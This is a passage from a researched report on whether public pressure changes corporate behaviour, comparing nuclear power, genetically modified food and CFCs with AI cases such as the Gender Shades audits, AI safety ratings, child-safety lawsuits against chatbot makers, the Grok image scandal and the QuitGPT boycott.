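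| What else could explain the change | Rising costs, slower growth in demand, high interest rates | Distrust after mad cow disease; cheap alternatives | New evidence; the chance to sell substitutes |

### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. They later cancelled more than 100 of about 230 projects, and nearly half of those cancellations came after construction had begun (POWER, 2018).

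Anti-nuclear campaigners claim some of the credit for turning the public against nuclear power. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, police arrested 18 protesters in 1976 and more than 1,400 the following spring, and about 18,000 people attended a rally in 1978. An organiser's account in Waging Nonviolence (2024) describes how these protests prepared the public for Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania plant in March 1979. Devanney, in *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, gives the early protests less credit. Voters in about half a dozen states rejected proposals to halt nuclear construction in 1976, and Americans favoured new plants by two to one until 1978, with opinion turning only after the accident.

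Much of the decline in US demand for new reactors came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, although Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 took place before the accident. Koomey adds in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

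The economics of building reactors had changed. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year when utilities planned these reactors, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by about 3%. Utilities normally aimed for 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, a serious problem for utilities borrowing to build plants that would earn nothing for years. NRRI (1980), a research institute on utility regulation, found that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade.

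Activists may have caused part of that increase. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1989) blamed rising costs partly on outdated licensing and partly on unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups. *The impact of social activism on corporate nonmarket performance*, which covers 1970 to 1995, links protests to regulators' decisions on how much profit nuclear utilities could earn. The link was strongest where regulators shared the activists' politics.

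The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how public pressure and high costs could combine. Most local people supported the plant at first, but after Three Mile Island, protesters drew attention to how hard it would be to evacuate the area in an emergency. The plant was already on course to cost at least five times the first estimate, and the dispute added years of delay. The company finished the reactor but never ran it commercially.

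Public pressure probably stopped a few nuclear plants, such as Shoreham, and made others more expensive. Even without that pressure, utilities would have had little reason to order many reactors in the 1980s.

Protest may have done more for the safety of existing nuclear plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to activists who learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants. Utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong interest in one another's safety because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

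Anti-nuclear protests tended to increase after a utility cancelled a reactor, apparently because the victory encouraged activists. An AI developer might reasonably fear the same result, which would make it less willing to offer a first concession.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the 1979 nuclear accident to study how a frightening but limited AI accident might lead to new laws. The comparison is useful, but utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then. An AI industry with growing sales would have much more to lose from strict rules and more money to spend on fighting them.

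### Genetically modified food in Europe

European shoppers did not reject genetically modified food at first. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began to sell a clearly labelled, cheaper purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. Later that year, Europe began to receive American soya in which traders had mixed a modified variety with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which processed foods contained the modified kind.

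Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against imports of genetically modified crops. The British public was receptive because the government, after years of reassurances, had admitted in March 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people. In August 1998, the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that a diet of genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were running their own campaigns.

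The supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand food. In spring 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé took similar steps. Each company risked losing shoppers to a rival that moved first.

Lawmakers were acting at the same time. The European Union had required labels on food containing genetically modified soya or maize since 1998. The law did not require supermarkets to remove these ingredients, but a company that kept them would have had to tell its customers. The EU stopped approving new genetically modified products late that year, and in June 1999 several governments declared that they would block further approvals until stricter rules were in place. Approvals resumed in 2004.

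Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence that consumer pressure can influence companies. Food companies in Europe changed what they sold within about a year, before any law forced them to. Nestlé and Unilever continued to use genetically modified ingredients in the United States, where shoppers objected less. The companies had the same scientific evidence in both markets, so new safety findings can't explain the difference. Mad cow disease may explain part of it, since it had recently given European shoppers a reason to distrust official assurances about food.

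Avoiding modified soya was also cheap, because soya was often a minor ingredient and food makers could use another oil or buy unmodified soya from Brazil. The retailers did not own the technology. Monsanto, the American company that had developed the modified soya, lost a large part of its expected European market but kept selling modified seed elsewhere.

Farmers also kept feeding the modified soya to their animals. Europe still imports large quantities of it, and the law does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from those animals. Most shoppers don't know about the practice, and supermarkets have faced much less pressure to change it.

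### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. The warning received wide coverage, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols. In 1975, the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. The US government banned most CFC aerosols from 1978.

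Consumers had good alternatives, such as roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and manufacturers could use other propellants, some of them cheaper. A company could also label its cans CFC-free.

The other uses of CFCs were harder to give up, and few people knew about them. A family could not easily replace the coolant in its refrigerator, and most buyers of electronics did not know that manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. These uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned to about its earlier peak.

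DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reliable evidence showed that they endangered health. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed less likely. Aerosol sales had already fallen by then, which suggests that consumers alone were not enough to change the company's plans.

In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, with governments negotiating a treaty, DuPont supported international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive still refused a request from three senators to stop production. Later that month, a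 scientific panel reported stronger evidence of ozone loss, and the company announced it would phase out CFCs completely.

DuPont's last step is easier to explain by the new evidence than by a change in public opinion, because it came within days of the panel's report. The treaty had also made the decision less costly, since DuPont's competitors faced the same limits and every buyer of CFCs would soon need a substitute that DuPont hoped to sell. The public still played an important part, because consumers had ended a large use of CFCs early and shown politicians that the issue mattered to voters.

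### How far the same conditions hold for AI

Substitutes made it cheaper for companies to give in to public pressure. *Why are some boycotts more successful than others*, published by AIER, an American economic research institute, argues that a boycott's success also depends largely on substitutes, and that it is less likely to succeed the harder it is for people to switch. People who switched from aerosols to roll-on deodorants stopped using CFCs. A chatbot user can switch in minutes, but probably to another frontier developer, which may be training equally dangerous models. Switching chatbots therefore mainly changes which company gets the user's money.

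No substitute yet offers the benefits of a more capable general model without the risks. Some businesses could use smaller or specialised models for routine work, which might reduce the money available for frontier training. Campaigners could ask large customers to do this, but the request would be harder to explain than a boycott of one company. The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), the marketing professor Yakov Bart says that boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power.

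Buyers must also be able to see the product. People who use a chatbot offered under its own name can judge some of what it does, including how it responds to children, but they can't see how carefully the developer tests its models or which model it is training next. Other businesses build AI into software and customer services without making the supplier obvious, much as farmers use modified soya. Campaigners therefore have a better chance of influencing chatbot features than of influencing internal research. Disclosure rules could help, as food labels did, but only if customers cared about what developers disclosed.

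A rule that binds competitors mattered most where change was expensive. European supermarkets dropped cheap ingredients without one, but DuPont moved decisively only when the Montreal Protocol was about to limit its rivals too. Halting frontier training is much more like DuPont's problem than the supermarkets', and no comparable treaty binds AI developers. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made staying out less profitable. An AI treaty would need a similar penalty, and inspectors might find a secret training run harder to detect than the production of a known chemical.

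Even the threat of regulation can influence companies. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models a firm that improves its own practices to prevent public regulation. AI developers may adopt safety frameworks for the same reason. If so, campaigns could improve company practices by making a law seem likely, even if it never passes, but the improvements might weaken once the threat was gone.

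The nuclear case also differs from AI today because utilities were already losing interest in reactors, as they had more capacity than they needed. AI use is growing, and developers expect large profits from better models. Campaigners who want a halt are therefore asking developers to give up a growing business before a good substitute exists, which none of these industries did.

### Pressure about the wrong risk

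Successful campaigns can do harm if the public fears the wrong thing. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that nuclear power appears to cause fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, even including the expected cancer deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more early deaths a year from air pollution, yet people tend to worry more about radiation.

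Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. They warn against taking the worldwide figure literally. The American figure is particularly doubtful, because US utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths by replacing fossil fuels, but this assumes that the industry could have overcome its other problems.

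Makarin and colleagues also found that the lack of new plants kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that these reactors were more likely to have accidents. Public fear may therefore have made nuclear power less safe. Environmental campaigners used that fear, and so did fossil fuel interests. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against it.

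Opponents of nuclear power can reply that its good safety record is partly their achievement, since protests and accidents led to stricter rules. Few of them were asking for more coal, and they also worried about radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, which a count of deaths from air pollution doesn't include.

There is a similar dispute over genetically modified food. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. By that standard, the fears that led European shops to stop selling modified food were mistaken. Those fears may also have hurt people in Zambia, which refused American food aid containing modified maize during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because of health fears and partly to protect its exports to Europe. But the critics had other objections, including the power of seed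 companies and the growing use of weedkillers. The National Academies confirmed that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a serious problem in some places.

AI campaigners could make a similar mistake. They might frighten people away from useful medical systems, or win rules for chatbots while companies kept training more dangerous models in private. They might also slow a careful developer and lose its customers to a reckless one, much as utilities that gave up reactors often burned coal instead. Whether a concession makes people safer therefore depends partly on what replaces the thing a company gives up.

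## Audits and ratings that name AI companies

Publicity can make AI companies fix a measurable fault. In 2018, two researchers named three companies whose software often mistook darker-skinned women for men, and all three soon released better versions. Companies have responded less to ratings of their overall safety, which are much more expensive to improve.

### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Face analysis software guesses traits such as sex or age from a photograph, whereas face recognition software identifies the person. Existing sets of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, so they made their own set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist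 rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and they called ratings one to three "lighter" and four to six "darker".

In April and May 2017, they had each product label every face as male or female.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

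A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% would not have known that its system was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women.

To check whether poor photographs from some African parliaments explained the difference, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa's parliament, whose portraits were good and whose members varied widely in skin colour. All three products still did worst on darker women, who accounted for every one of Microsoft's errors there.

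### The retest of named and unnamed companies

The researchers sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were. They published the names in February 2018, with a video and a website, and the New York Times covered the study. Naming several competitors at once put each under pressure to fix its product before the others did.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three products again in August 2018 with the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small American firm, neither of which the first audit had named.

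| | Named in 2018? | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

After the audit, the named companies' average error rate on darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. The two unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in 2018, only slightly below the named companies' original 30.0%.

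Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the 19-point difference between the two groups in 2018 does not measure the effect of naming. Amazon and Kairos might have been improving too. But to match the named companies' improvement of about 22.5 points, they would have had to start with an average error of about 49%, which is no better than tossing a coin, so the named companies almost certainly improved more.

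### Other explanations for the improvement

It is less certain that the audited companies improved because of the audit. The comparison covers only five companies, so one or two can determine the result. IBM's error rate in 2018 was only 5.5 percentage points lower than Kairos's, so most of the difference between the audited and unaudited companies comes from Microsoft and Megvii.

Of the companies the first audit had not named, Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly discussed that audit. Kairos had therefore already been exposed to some of the publicity, which would make the comparison understate the audit's effect. But the comparison could overstate the effect if Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which the audit did name, had better research teams or earlier plans to improve.

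In a statement that Quartz quoted in 2018, IBM said it had already been working on a more accurate version for nine months. This is plausible, because IBM released that version 66 days after the researchers wrote to it, which is quick for a major overhaul. Microsoft and Megvii improved the most and took about six months, so they could have started after hearing about the results, though Microsoft also said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions.

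IBM's announcement also shows why an outsider should do the retesting. The company reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

Companies might also have improved only on the published test. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues checked this in October 2019 with new photographs of 80 celebrities. They compared each product's accuracy for the groups it served best and worst.

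| Gap between best and worst group, 2019 | Guessing sex | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon (named in 2019) | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai (never named) | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft's improvement also held for faces from outside the original test. Amazon released a new version after the second audit named it, and its gap in guessing sex almost disappeared. The celebrity photographs may have been easier than the parliamentary ones, but Clarifai still did badly on them. Amazon's improvement after being named therefore strengthens the case that publicity made a difference.

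But companies had apparently fixed only the fault the researchers publicised. The same Microsoft and Amazon products still estimated the ages of darker-skinned women far less accurately than those of lighter-skinned people.

The repair also gave the three named companies a more accurate product to sell, as their overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. To make its software fairer, however, IBM collected photos of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

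### Police sales and the protests of June 2020

Civil rights groups wanted companies to stop selling face recognition to police. Better accuracy could not satisfy that demand, because a more accurate system can make surveillance more effective. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and nearly 100 other organisations asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to governments, and the next year they asked Microsoft and Google too. Shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police. According to Crockford, who directs a technology programme at the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, Amazon and Microsoft refused and carried on as before.

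A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM announced that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software (Meyer, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, 2020). Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its face recognition product for a year (Vanian, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, 2020). Microsoft said that week that it would not let police use its face recognition technology until Congress passed a law to regulate it.

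The protests best explain the timing. Amazon had known about its error rates for more than a year and refused to stop, then gave way 16 days after Floyd's death. IBM (2020) announced its exit in a letter to Congress about police reform, and ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes the passage that names Floyd. The ACLU (2020) said it had taken Amazon two years to get to this point. That fairly credits persistence, but it also means two years of campaigning and audits had not been enough.

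The audits probably helped determine what the companies gave up. Face recognition was a police technology with a well-known racial bias, which made it an obvious choice to drop. Amazon kept more than 2,000 partnerships between police and Ring, its doorbell-camera company. However, it may have valued those partnerships more than face recognition, which would also have made face recognition easier to give up.

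IBM gave up fairly little by leaving the face recognition market, and its exit put pressure on Amazon. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020), said that IBM was not a big player but that its letter put Amazon "in political danger" because Congress was considering a police reform bill at the time. IBM's restraint made Amazon look worse, although one company's restraint usually helps its rival in a race between two developers.

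In May 2021, shortly before its pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". The ACLU (2021) welcomed the decision but asked lawmakers to end police use of face recognition, whichever company sold it. Fight for the Future objected in *Civil rights groups score Amazon win* (2021) that Amazon could resume sales at any time. Police also had other suppliers. NEC licensed face recognition to about 20 law enforcement agencies, and the French company Idemia worked with the New York Police Department. The companies that withdrew therefore lost some business, but police use of face recognition continued.

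### How the AI Safety Index sets its grades

Several groups now rate frontier developers on overall safety, which is much harder to measure than an error rate. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition was published in July. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. A two-page summary from the institute lists "creating reputational pressure" among the index's aims.

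The institute's staff collect public evidence and send the companies a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then give each company letter grades in the areas they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so a whistleblower policy may matter a lot to one and very little to another. The institute converts the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averages the six results.

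Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for information sharing (3.3), a B for governance (3.0), a B− for both current harms and its safety framework (2.7 each), a C+ for risk assessment (2.3) and a D+ for existential safety (1.3). These average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66, presumably because the institute uses the exact averages instead of the rounded letter grades. Either number gives a C+, the highest overall grade in this edition.

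| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | D− |

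Four companies got a lower grade than in December, and only Meta got a higher one. Some of this may come from changes to the index. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points below a C+, so its lower grade could reflect a tiny change in score.

Meta was the only one of six companies to fail the first edition in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, but it has improved since. By 2026 it had published a safety framework with more detail about which risks it considers. Its low grade may have encouraged this, but so may approaching deadlines under new laws in American states and the European Union. Meta had also reorganised its leadership.

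xAI went the other way. It did not answer the 2026 survey and fell from fourth place to seventh.

### What companies have done in response

Companies have responded to ratings most clearly by disclosing more. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five developers answered the survey for the December edition and gave the public new information. Five also answered in 2026. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind have revealed some details of theirs through the survey or in related documents.

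A rating that covers only transparency provides better evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of scoring on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, computing power and usage rules. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Every company scored in both rounds published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports.

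Part of the rise came from a change in method. In the first round, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In the second, they asked companies to submit reports, which made it easy for companies to earn points by disclosing facts they had not published before. Still, the researchers' request led the companies to make those facts public.

The average fell to about 41 by the end of 2025, erasing much of the progress. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had replaced many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training and stopped doing so in 2025, even though it remained one of the highest scorers.

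Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can move companies away from the bottom without giving them a reason to aim for the top. The three highest scorers, including IBM with 95, mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

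Neither rating has stopped companies from weakening promises that would be expensive to keep. The 2026 safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported the finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges. Unlike Microsoft's repair of its face analysis software, a pause would not give a developer a better product to sell.

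### Objections to safety ratings

Critics can object that ratings give more weight to documents than to conduct, and Meta's result partly supports this objection. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, largely because of its safety framework, risk assessments and governance, but it ranks below both on current harms, the area that depends most on how products behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

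The institute accepts much of this. It says it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It replies that it also uses safety tests, news reports and records of past incidents, and the experts sometimes mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its policy. For example, they criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from speaking against the company. Documents still have some value, because without them the experts could not have seen that companies had weakened their pledges.

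The raters' own aims are another problem. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed the statement calling for one and whether it answered the institute's survey. Several of the experts are also campaigners. David Krueger proposed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation.

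The institute replies that it chose experts without conflicts of interest, that they grade independently and that it publishes the evidence they used. Its policy aims also seem to have little effect on the ranking. Both disputed indicators belong to the information sharing area. Leaving out that area and averaging the other five letter grades lowers every company's score, but the only change in order is that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, with which it was practically tied. Experts with different views might still have graded the remaining areas more generously, especially existential safety, in which no company got higher than a D+.

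Agreement between ratings is only limited reassurance, because the raters share material. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit with its own ranking, and uses some of SaferAI's evidence. For safety research, it draws on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman. If one of these groups overlooks something or misreads a company's policy, the same mistake can affect the company's grade in more than one rating.

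## Campaigns by users, parents and local residents

Parents, customers and people who live near data centres have all won changes from AI companies since 2025. They did best when they asked for something specific and a court, regulator or local council could make refusal expensive. There is little sign that any of these changes made a company more careful about catastrophic risk. In one case, customers got a company to bring back a model that critics considered bad for its users.

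### Chatbots and children

Megan Garcia sued Character.ai in October 2024. Her son, who was 14 when he died, had become attached to one of the chatbot characters on the company's app. Character.ai added warnings and built a separate model for teenagers, but it still let them have open-ended conversations with its characters.

The issue became much bigger on 14 August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, Meta had approved these rules and removed them only when Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and a bipartisan group of senators asked Meta to explicitly forbid such conversations.

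On 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They sought damages and a court order requiring age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and get an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which users were under 18 from how they used ChatGPT, and gave them stricter settings. It did not agree to end every conversation about self-harm.

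Meta said at the end of August that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls. Character.ai had already gone further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters within four weeks.

Character.ai gave up the most, because those conversations were its main product. Its chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of users, so the company could bear the loss. Meta gave up almost nothing by deleting a few paragraphs from its rules. OpenAI also gave up little by adding parental controls, partly because teenagers can easily avoid them by refusing to link their account to a parent's or by opening another account.

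The companies also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including these three, to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. On 28 October, the day before Character.ai's announcement, two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company can't have planned such a large change in a day, but it probably knew that lawmakers were considering a ban. It cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for its decision.

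OpenAI's timing is more closely tied to the Raines' lawsuit. The company said it was describing its plans early because of recent tragedies, which suggests that it was already working on some of those plans. The lawsuit probably affected when OpenAI introduced parental controls more than whether it would ever have done so.

For a year, Garcia's lawsuit alone did not make Character.ai exclude minors. But in May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss it, which made large damages a real possibility. The lawsuits also brought forward two parents, Garcia and Matthew Raine, who could tell journalists and lawmakers exactly what had happened. Both testified to the Senate in September.

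### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, people began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs on Musk's social network, X. Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined a week of this activity. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. Some images sexualised children.

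The public demanded that X stop letting people do this. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January. Four days later, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. The British government criticised this as turning an abusive tool into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*).

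X gave way on 14 January, saying that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Radio Royal's *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation ongoing* quotes the company's statement that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block people from generating such images where they were illegal. According to Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*, the announcement came hours after California disclosed its own investigation.

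After the first wave of bad publicity, X restricted the feature to paying users. It extended the restrictions to paying users only after governments had blocked Grok or started formal proceedings, which suggests that regulators prompted the second concession. The effects of public anger and regulation are hard to separate, though, because the anger led to the investigations within days.

The restrictions also left gaps. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. The changes reportedly applied to the public Grok account but not to the separate Grok assistant on X. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the announcement but continued its investigation. In February, Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the law did not cover every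 kind of AI chatbot. X had therefore acted first on the public account, where the images were most visible and the regulator's power was clearest.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Donald Trump. It grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic had just refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

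QuitGPT soon claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this number included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared the news on social media. By June, the campaign's own count of pledges to cancel was 700,000, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the Pentagon deal, so less than 0.1% of them would have cancelled even if everyone had kept their pledge.

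Independent data confirm that some people left ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower estimates that Americans deleted the app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the previous day. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) adds that new American downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% the next. Claude's downloads roughly doubled over two days.

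Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* reports that two other data firms saw the same rise in Claude downloads but warned that politics might not be the only reason. Anthropic had advertised Claude during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. Still, an advertisement in early February can't explain such a large and sudden jump in ChatGPT uninstalls the day after the deal.

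OpenAI loses revenue when users cancel their subscriptions, which deleting the app does not do. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers at the time, or one for every 18 weekly users. If the 700,000 people who pledged were typical users, about 39,000 of them paid. At $20 a month, OpenAI would lose a little over $9 million a year if they all cancelled. If all 700,000 paid, the loss would be $168 million. Both amounts were small for a company whose annual revenue was already above $20 billion.

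People also cancel AI subscriptions for ordinary reasons. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a study of card payments in which the biggest providers kept fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. If that rate applied to all 50 million of OpenAI's subscribers, the company would normally lose about 700,000 of them every ten days. Some customers also leave for a competitor's newer model, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. A boycott could therefore be quite large without showing up clearly in a year's sales.

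OpenAI responded within three days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he should not have rushed the deal and promised to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept the contract. Its employees had also objected, and some had publicly supported Anthropic's position, so customers may not have been the main reason for the new wording.

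The boycott probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its revenue, much as earlier boycotts did to other companies. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June, according to AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026). That rules out a mass departure, but it doesn't prove growth since February, because a monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one. The same column mentions a fall in paid subscriptions. Some of the people who left might have been boycotters, but many simply preferred another product.

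### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers had won a faster and more complete victory the previous summer, when they demanded the return of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. GPT-4o had a warm, talkative style, and many people had become attached to it. Some said losing it was like losing a friend. Others had built their work around it or complained that GPT-5 gave short, cold answers.

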